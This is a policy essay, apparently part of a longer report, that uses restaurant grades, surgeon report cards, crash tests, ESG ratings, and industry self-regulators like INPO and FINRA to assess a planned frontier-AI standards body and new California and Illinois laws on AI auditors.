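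The original equation also had a mathematical flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, since clean kitchens shouldn't affect them. Between the years before and after the cards, food poisoning admissions changed by −0.19 on a logarithmic scale in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California. Admissions for other digestive illnesses rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The effect of the cards should be the difference between the two areas in food poisoning, minus the difference in other illnesses:

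(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

That is practically zero. But Jin and Leslie's equation allowed the two kinds of illness to follow separate trends only in Los Angeles. Everywhere else it forced them to share one trend, which here is the average of −0.19 and 0.09, or −0.05:

(−0.19 − (−0.05)) − (0.08 − (−0.05)) = −0.27

This looks like a fall of about a quarter, although Los Angeles had done no better than its neighbours. In the original comparison with the whole state, correcting the equation shrinks the estimated effect by a third to a half but doesn't remove it, so the outbreak is a more important problem than the error in the equation.

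In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by the decline relative to the rest of California. They agreed that Los Angeles had not done significantly better than the rest of Southern California, and suggested that its grade cards might have improved kitchens across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded that Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles and that inspectors needed months to reach Los Angeles's 20,000 or so restaurants. Any benefit should therefore have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, but the original method shows an equally large effect across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998.

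Handan-Nader and Ho have the stronger argument. The cards may still have prevented some illness, but the Los Angeles data don't show it. Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners responded still stands.

Firestone and Hedberg (2018) found, in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, that salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced restaurant grades. As with the Los Angeles comparison, the fall may be due to something else that changed in the city at the same time. Ho had also found, in *Fudging the Nudge*, that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the grades were unreliable.

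### Heart surgeons and sicker patients

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states also published figures for individual surgeons. Death is the outcome patients care about most, and hospitals can't easily hide it, but surgeons can influence who has the operation.

The states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were. But doctors can see differences between patients that databases don't record, such as how severe their diabetes is. A surgeon who turns away the more severe cases will have a better score without operating any better.

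In an invented example, a region has 900 healthier heart patients and 200 sicker ones, and the official adjustment doesn't distinguish between them. The healthier patients have a 2% chance of dying whether they get surgery or drugs. The sicker patients have a 10% chance with surgery and a 20% chance with drugs. After the state publishes a report card, surgeons turn away 100 of the sicker patients and operate on 100 more of the healthier ones.

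| | Before the report card | After the report card |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery, healthier patients | 800 (16 deaths) | 900 (18 deaths) |
| Surgery, sicker patients | 200 (20 deaths) | 100 (10 deaths) |
| **Published death rate for surgery** | **3.6%** | **2.8%** |
| Drugs, healthier patients | 100 (2 deaths) | 0 |
| Drugs, sicker patients | 0 | 100 (20 deaths) |
| **Deaths among all 1,100 patients** | **38** | **48** |

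The published death rate falls by more than a fifth, but the surgeons are no more skilled than before and ten more people die.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, found signs that something like this had happened. They studied elderly Americans who had a heart attack or bypass surgery between 1987 and 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states. The heart attack patients were key because surgeons couldn't choose who was in that group, since almost everyone who survives the first moments goes to hospital.

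The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point in the two states relative to other states. Earlier studies had taken similar falls as evidence that the report cards improved care. But bypass patients in the two states had also become healthier, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, while heart attack patients had not.

The heart attack patients' results were much worse. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but only on healthier patients, who gained little from them. Sicker patients became about two percentage points more likely to return to hospital with heart failure, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence on their deaths is less clear, since one version of the analysis found a significant increase and another did not. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to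 accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

The report cards had some benefits. Teaching hospitals, which probably had better surgeons, treated a larger share of the sickest patients. The study also covers at most the first four years, so it would have missed any slower improvement. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) cites later work by Chen and Meinecke, who found that public report cards led to both patient selection and better quality.

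Wisconsin and California avoided part of the problem by publishing death rates for an illness instead of an operation, so a hospital couldn't improve its figures just by refusing to operate on someone. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that these report cards changed who had surgery, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to other states. The evidence is thin, because California's scheme began only in the last year of the study and both states used less detailed medical data. But the same principle supports AVERI's proposal to audit whole companies instead of single models.

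### Crash tests and road deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is an American nonprofit that crash-tests new cars and rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. Car insurers fund it, and carmakers don't pay for their ratings.

Insurers pay many of the medical bills, legal claims and repairs that follow a crash. If IIHS rated a dangerous car as good, more people would buy it and the insurers that fund IIHS would face more claims. A credit rating agency, by contrast, could earn more fees by rating a borrower too highly. The insurers' incentive is imperfect because they lose little when a rating is too harsh and can raise premiums to cover deaths they expect. It also depends on insurers having to pay for the harm, and those that exclude AI from their policies wouldn't.

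IIHS has checked its ratings against real deaths. It began testing side impacts in 2003 and later compared the results with federal data on crashes from 2000 to 2009. Drivers of cars rated good were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of cars rated poor, according to Torque News' *IIHS report shows safer side impact ratings do save lives*. The reduction was 64% for cars rated acceptable and 49% for those rated marginal. These figures account for the driver's age and gender and the vehicle's type and weight. The researchers also included only cars whose side airbags protected both head and torso, as Automotive Fleet reports, so the differences weren't just due to whether a car had airbags.

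By 2012 nearly every car earned a good rating in IIHS's main frontal test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. So IIHS added a harder test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated good in this test were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The full study, *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found a reduction of 11% for acceptable cars and 5% for marginal ones, though the 5% figure wasn't statistically significant. The effect is probably smaller than in the side test because many frontal crashes don't resemble the new test.

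IIHS carried out these studies of its own ratings, which is a reason for some caution. An earlier study, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), found that better-rated cars generally had fewer driver deaths, but not in every group of vehicles. Still, few other ratings can be checked against an outcome as important as deaths.

Carmakers redesigned their cars after the tests began. In the first two years of IIHS's side test, about a third of the vehicles tested earned a good rating, and Automotive Fleet reports that the share later reached 78% of current designs. The 2012 test hit the driver's side, and some carmakers responded by strengthening only that side. Designing for the test still made those cars stronger, but it left out the passenger's side, so IIHS added a test for that too.

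IIHS estimates that five of its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives. This total is less certain than the differences in death rates, because carmakers would probably have made some of the improvements without the tests.

Adding harder tests also kept the ratings useful. In Los Angeles, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% when the cards began to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some of that rise may reflect cleaner kitchens, but when most restaurants have an A, the grade doesn't help diners much in choosing between them.

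### Companies rated on their environmental records

Several agencies rate large companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, mainly for investors. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that after KLD, one of the first of these agencies, began rating many more companies, those that received poor environmental ratings later improved more than the others. An earlier version of the study, *Shamed and Able* (2007), covered more than 650 companies and found the largest gains among poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply.

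The companies hadn't asked for a rating, so the result doesn't come from keen companies volunteering to be rated. But companies with terrible records have the most room to improve, and some might have improved without KLD's ratings.

Praise may have the opposite effect. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a later study of KLD's first ratings in the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings went on to perform worse. A rating could therefore narrow the gap between the best and worst companies without making the industry much cleaner. An AI company that learns it is far ahead of its competitors may also see less reason to keep improving.

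KLD's environmental criticism predicted companies' later conduct better than its praise did. *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, by Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, found that companies with more environmental "concerns" on their KLD record went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules. The "strengths" KLD listed didn't predict pollution or rule-breaking.

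The agencies also disagree with one another. In an early version of their research, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon found an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of five agencies, according to MIT Sloan, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Credit rating agencies agree far more closely. In the published study, *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), they examined six agencies and divided the disagreement into three parts:

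- Measurement (56%): agencies judge the same subject using different evidence. For example, one might judge how a company treats workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Scope (38%): agencies cover different subjects. One might include lobbying while another leaves it out.
- Weights (6%): agencies disagree about how much each subject should count.

Agreeing on weights would therefore do little to make the ratings more similar. The researchers also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its scores on particular subjects. The reviewers behind the AI Safety Index's letter grades already know the companies' reputations, so their overall opinions could influence their grades in the same way.

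When ESG ratings conflict, a company can't easily tell what to improve, and it can advertise the best one. A single official method would remove the disagreement, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose one because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies would learn to manipulate. Berg (2025) expects the disagreement to continue because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome, whereas credit ratings can be checked against whether the borrower repaid.

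### When public grades work

A grade is most useful when people can check it against an outcome that matters and happens often enough to count. Crash ratings can be checked this way because there are many road deaths. Restaurant grades were harder to check against food poisoning, because Jin and Leslie could attribute only about 300 to 430 hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles to food, and one bad batch of eggs could hide any effect of cleaner kitchens. AI evaluators can count successful jailbreaks, or agents that delete files they shouldn't, and compare their ratings with incidents that customers report. They can't do this for catastrophes, so grades for catastrophic risk will probably remain as hard to verify as ESG ratings.

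The people who see the grade also need to be able to act on it. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in which the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to those with higher scores. Adding a warning for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that had received one warning became less likely to get another. The city had already collected the scores, but customers now saw them while deciding where to eat. An AI rating might likewise have more effect if it appeared on the page where a business chooses a model rather than on a nonprofit's website.

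Diners who avoid a dirty kitchen protect their own health, but someone who chooses a chatbot gains little personally from its safeguards against biological weapons. So ordinary customers are unlikely to press companies much on the dangers that worry AI watchdogs most. Investors have more money at stake, but at SpaceX they had almost no power over the founder. Governments are a more promising audience because they buy AI systems and have to deal with harm to the public.

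Finally, the easiest way to get a better grade should be to do a better job. Leslie warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005) that American health plans might respond to a report card by trying to raise their grades, even if it measured the wrong things. Heart surgeons could improve their scores by refusing patients, while carmakers had to strengthen their cars. An AI company can raise its score for a safety framework by adding a few paragraphs, but to make its model harder to jailbreak, it has to improve the safeguards, at least against the attacks the tester knows about.

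## The companies' planned standards body and the state laws on AI auditors

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards body for frontier AI, which would help decide how developers test their models and who is qualified to audit them. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under government supervision. California and Illinois have also passed laws on AI auditing. The planned body would have no legal power, and the binding parts of the state laws don't apply until 2028 or 2029.

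### Hassabis's proposal

The idea for the standards body comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. His July 2026 proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for a US body with federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as "frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Companies would advise on the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that developers couldn't tune their models to them. Hassabis thinks the body would need top researchers and a lot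 of computing power, so most of its money would come from the industry.

Testers sometimes get only days with a model, so a month would be a big improvement, but "up to 30 days" could mean only two days. A bigger weakness is that the tests are tied to public release, so they would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a stronger body, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, that could block a model's release from the agency's first day. Hassabis preferred a body that could start quickly, and he hoped to have it running within months, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

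### What the companies have confirmed and what is only reported

On 9 September OpenAI said it would work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It also said that industry standards would complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them. Six days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

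Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

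Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, adds a fourth task, which is to spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. This could be useful. OpenAI and The Midas Project disagreed about what OpenAI's safety framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a shared definition written before the release might have settled the matter. But the companies would also have a large say in how their own promises were defined.

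The working group hadn't decided whether the Standards Authority would test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that CAISI had the resources to do enough.

There was still no public sign of a launch in early December. On 30 November OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*, so at least one founder was still working on what such standards might contain.

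The lack of oversight was only partly the companies' choice. They first wanted a federally supervised body, but a draft White House order to create one didn't get enough support inside the Trump administration. Wallstreetcn reports that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it, and that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) mentions reports that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

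The reported candidates for senior posts include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. For scientific adviser, the group had considered Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, and Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR. The group hadn't yet approached all the candidates, and some may no longer be under consideration.

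Barnes would bring expertise, and METR has been willing to criticise these companies. But METR assesses all three founding companies, and the Standards Authority would certify assessors. If Barnes took the post without leaving METR, outsiders would find it much harder to regard METR as independent of the companies.

### What FINRA has that the AI body would lack

FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, monitors trading for manipulation and licenses the people who sell securities. Its members fund it through fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026). This gives it the same conflict of interest the Standards Authority would have, but three features limit the damage.

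- Compulsory membership: federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and no rival association competes with FINRA for members.
- Penalties: FINRA can fine or suspend a firm or an individual broker. It can also expel a firm, which ends the firm's business with the public because it can't legally operate as a non-member.
- Federal supervision: the SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties.

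As reported, the Standards Authority would start with voluntary membership and no federal supervision, and nobody has said what penalties it could impose. It could presumably expel an AI company, but that company could keep selling its models. Hassabis's original proposal would eventually have made the tests compulsory under federal oversight. A private body can't create either the legal requirement or the oversight on its own.

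Certifying auditors might give the Standards Authority some influence, for example if insurers or legislators began to insist on certified auditors. It would also be the riskiest of its tasks, because an auditor that angered all three founding companies might lose its certificate as well as their business. By contrast, the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors, answers to the SEC and not to the companies those auditors audit.

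Even with all its powers, FINRA hasn't stopped misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) studied every registered financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, about a third of them repeat offenders. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them. The economists could measure this because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records. The Standards Authority could do the same without any new law, by publishing each company's test results and safety incidents in a common format.

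### The charge that it would be a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the largest companies deciding who writes them.

This is a reasonable worry, because the Standards Authority would decide which models count as frontier models. Its founders could set the threshold so that it covers a competitor's next model, or require tests that only very rich companies can afford. Wallstreetcn reports that some people in the industry fear the Authority would exclude developers of open-weight models from writing the standards.

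As reported, though, Meta and many open-weight developers wouldn't face the first round of assessments. That creates the opposite problem, since a company outside the body could skip the tests and release its model sooner. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses Gomez's concern by reserving board seats for independent experts and open-source representatives, and exempting models that aren't at the frontier.

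Federal oversight would also have helped with antitrust law. Hassabis suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough. If three competitors privately agreed to delay their products, a customer or a prosecutor could call it collusion, however good their reasons. FINRA's rules have some protection from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises them.

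### Responsible Care: a promise without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Facing public anger and the threat of new laws, the American chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, which every member of the main trade association had to join. Its codes included pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. But in the programme's first decade companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check their reports, and there were no explicit penalties for falling short.

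King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other American chemical companies. They used a federal inventory of how much of each toxic chemical plants report releasing, and adjusted for plant size and each chemical's toxicity. Members' plants improved no faster than other companies', and some results suggest they improved more slowly.

Members had also tended to pollute more for their size and sector when they joined. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from sharing a label with cleaner competitors. It also has the most room to improve, so it is more striking that members didn't improve faster. The federal inventory relies on plants' own reports, so its figures are imperfect for members and non-members alike.

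In two later studies of American chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that Responsible Care raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants, but cut accidents by about two thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from everyday emissions.

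If that is right, a voluntary AI body should do best on harms that its members suffer themselves, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent damaging its developer's computers. It would probably do less about harms that fall mainly on outsiders, such as the misuse of a model to attack a hospital.

### INPO: inspection by competitors who weren't really competing

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

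Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. Some of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other plants, so they know where to look. They watch the staff at work, compare what they see with INPO's standards and grade the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how the other companies did, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

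In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had fewer than one. INPO very likely contributed to the decline, but the evidence for this is weaker than King and Lenox's. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was tightening its own rules at the same time.

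INPO's peer pressure had much more effect at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, after the government closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner, Philadelphia Electric, to fix the underlying problems. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent Philadelphia Electric a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's chairman and president both left.

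### What made the difference

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The trade association's members | Every US reactor operator | Nearly every US firm trading securities with the public | Three founders; other members undecided |
| Who checks them | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | FINRA's examiners | Undecided |
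| Cost of a bad result | None set | Pressure from other operators, higher premiums | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not announced |
| Government power | No agency supervised the programme | NRC can close a plant | SEC supervises FINRA | None planned |
| What the public sees | Companies' own reports | No plant grades | Penalties and brokers' records | Not announced |

INPO inspected its members and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Its members also knew that another meltdown anywhere might end nuclear power in the country, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. A chemical company was less exposed to its competitors' mistakes, and many of those competitors didn't belong to Responsible Care.

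Like the nuclear operators, the frontier AI companies are few, and a disaster at one would probably bring strict laws on all of them. But in the 1980s most power companies had a regional monopoly, so an engineer from one could help another run its reactor better without either company losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely. Anthropic wouldn't let METR publish evidence that might speed up other developers, so it is very unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers spend two weeks in its offices. The Standards Authority would therefore need inspectors with no ties to any member, and few people have the skills.

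INPO's secrecy is also a poor fit for the Standards Authority. Operators may speak more frankly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, and the NRC is there to protect the public if INPO fails. The Standards Authority has no regulator behind it, so if its grades were secret, the public would have to trust the companies both to run it honestly and to act on what it found.

### The Appia Foundation

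OpenAI also helped to found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria an assessor can apply. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says the specifications will cover the whole supply chain, because a model, the computers it runs on and the products built with it often come from different organisations.

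Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool that runs on another company's model in a third company's data centre. If all three were assessed against the same criteria, an assessor of the tool could rely on earlier assessments of the model and the data centre instead of starting again. Setting shared criteria is useful, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable or require any company to undergo an assessment.

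In the same statement, OpenAI lists eight other groups it takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum and international standards committees. Some overlap is normal in a young industry, but if several bodies write standards for the same thing, a company can choose the easiest standard and truthfully say it complies.

### Auditors by New Year's Eve

The first deadline for hiring auditors is 31 December 2026. The White House announced on 3 December that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will also form an internal team to monitor safety and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by the same date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have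 independent board committees review compliance by then.

The agreement includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives reportedly opposed a new regulator. But it is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company is also supposed to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards in place, so the auditor may begin with nothing definite to check.

A company that starts looking after the announcement has four weeks to choose an auditor. It may well hire one it already knows, and the White House deadlines don't include any test of whether that auditor is qualified or independent.

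### Three state laws

Illinois and California enacted three laws in 2026 that serve different purposes. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September.

| Law | What it creates | Who has to comply | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Criteria for designating independent verification organisations | Organisations that want the designation | From 1 January 2027 |
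| California AB 1405 | A register of AI auditors | Auditors who carry out "covered" audits | Register due by 1 January 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Large frontier developers | From 2028 |

Under California's SB 813, AI developers can choose whether to use the organisations designated to assess AI systems. A State Senate press release from the bill's author describes a flexible framework run by the state's Government Operations Agency. Organisations can apply for a designation, and the agency will set requirements for their expertise and methods.

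The bill used to offer developers much more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private certifier had approved. Developers would have had equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for a lenient certifier. A later version, described in an analysis from the California State Assembly, would have set up a state commission to write a minimum set of standards for AI systems based on California law and a more demanding set based on best practice.

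The enacted law is more modest, though it could still help a buyer or an insurer tell a serious assessor from a careless one. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part, as it could under the federal clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who isn't on the register from carrying out a covered AI audit in California. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both California laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Under that definition, a watchdog that grades companies from public documents almost certainly doesn't need to register. It is less clear whether METR would need to register to review Anthropic's risk reports, because SB 53 requires Anthropic to assess catastrophic risks and follow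 its own framework.

Lehane says AB 1405 also sets rules on auditors' independence, transparency and accountability. These rules matter more than the register, which doesn't show whether auditors sell consulting to the companies they audit or hope to work for them later. A useful independence rule would cover both conflicts of interest.

Neither California law requires frontier developers to commission an audit, so neither guarantees that the public will see one. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a company can comply by saying that none did.

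Illinois's SB 315 goes furthest. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will check whether each company follows its own published framework, so companies that make vague promises will pass more easily, as they do in The Midas Project's checks. But the auditors will be able to look for evidence that the public can't see.

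The developer is responsible for getting an audit, so it will presumably choose and pay the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat who were chosen and paid this way did not report most violations. Illinois could guard against this by having another auditor repeat part of the work each year, which would not require first changing how audits are paid for.

OpenAI supports all three laws. It endorsed the two California bills on the day Newsom signed them, so it gave up little by doing so. It says the recent jump in AI capabilities led it to back some bills it had not backed before. Its support for Illinois's law is more meaningful, since OpenAI is one of the few companies that will have to undergo the audits.

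Congress is considering stronger measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations like those in SB 813. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could test models before staff used them. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

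### Whether the law has come too early

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws. It argued that the state was creating its own rules for AI auditing while national and international standards were still developing, and that companies could face different requirements in each place as a result.

The objection is stronger for mandatory audits like those in Illinois, which still lack an agreed standard and enough qualified auditors. Without a standard, an auditor can't easily fail a company, because the company can always say that its own approach is reasonable. A weak audit could be worse than none if it convinced customers or regulators that someone had checked the company properly.

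Supporters of the laws reply that Illinois gives companies and auditors until 2028 to prepare, and that its auditors can work from the framework each company has published. They also argue that few people will train as auditors, or invest in an audit firm, before they can expect clients. Lehane argues that state laws can "demonstrate what workable safeguards look like", and that waiting too long is now a greater risk than taking an imperfect first step.

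The history of financial auditing gives both sides some support. In 1933, when the profession had no formal auditing standards, Congress began to require independent audits of companies selling shares to the public. Five years later, about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, turned out not to exist. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which didn't require them to visit the warehouses or ask customers whether they owed what the company claimed. In 1939 the profession's national institute told auditors to do both.

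The audit requirement helped create the standards, but only after a scandal exposed what the audits left out. Readers in 1937 would have known what to ask if the audit report had said that the auditors did not visit the warehouses. An AI audit could leave out something just as basic, such as whether the model the auditor tested is the one staff actually use. Until there is a common standard, Illinois could require every audit report to list the checks the auditor made and the ones it couldn't make.
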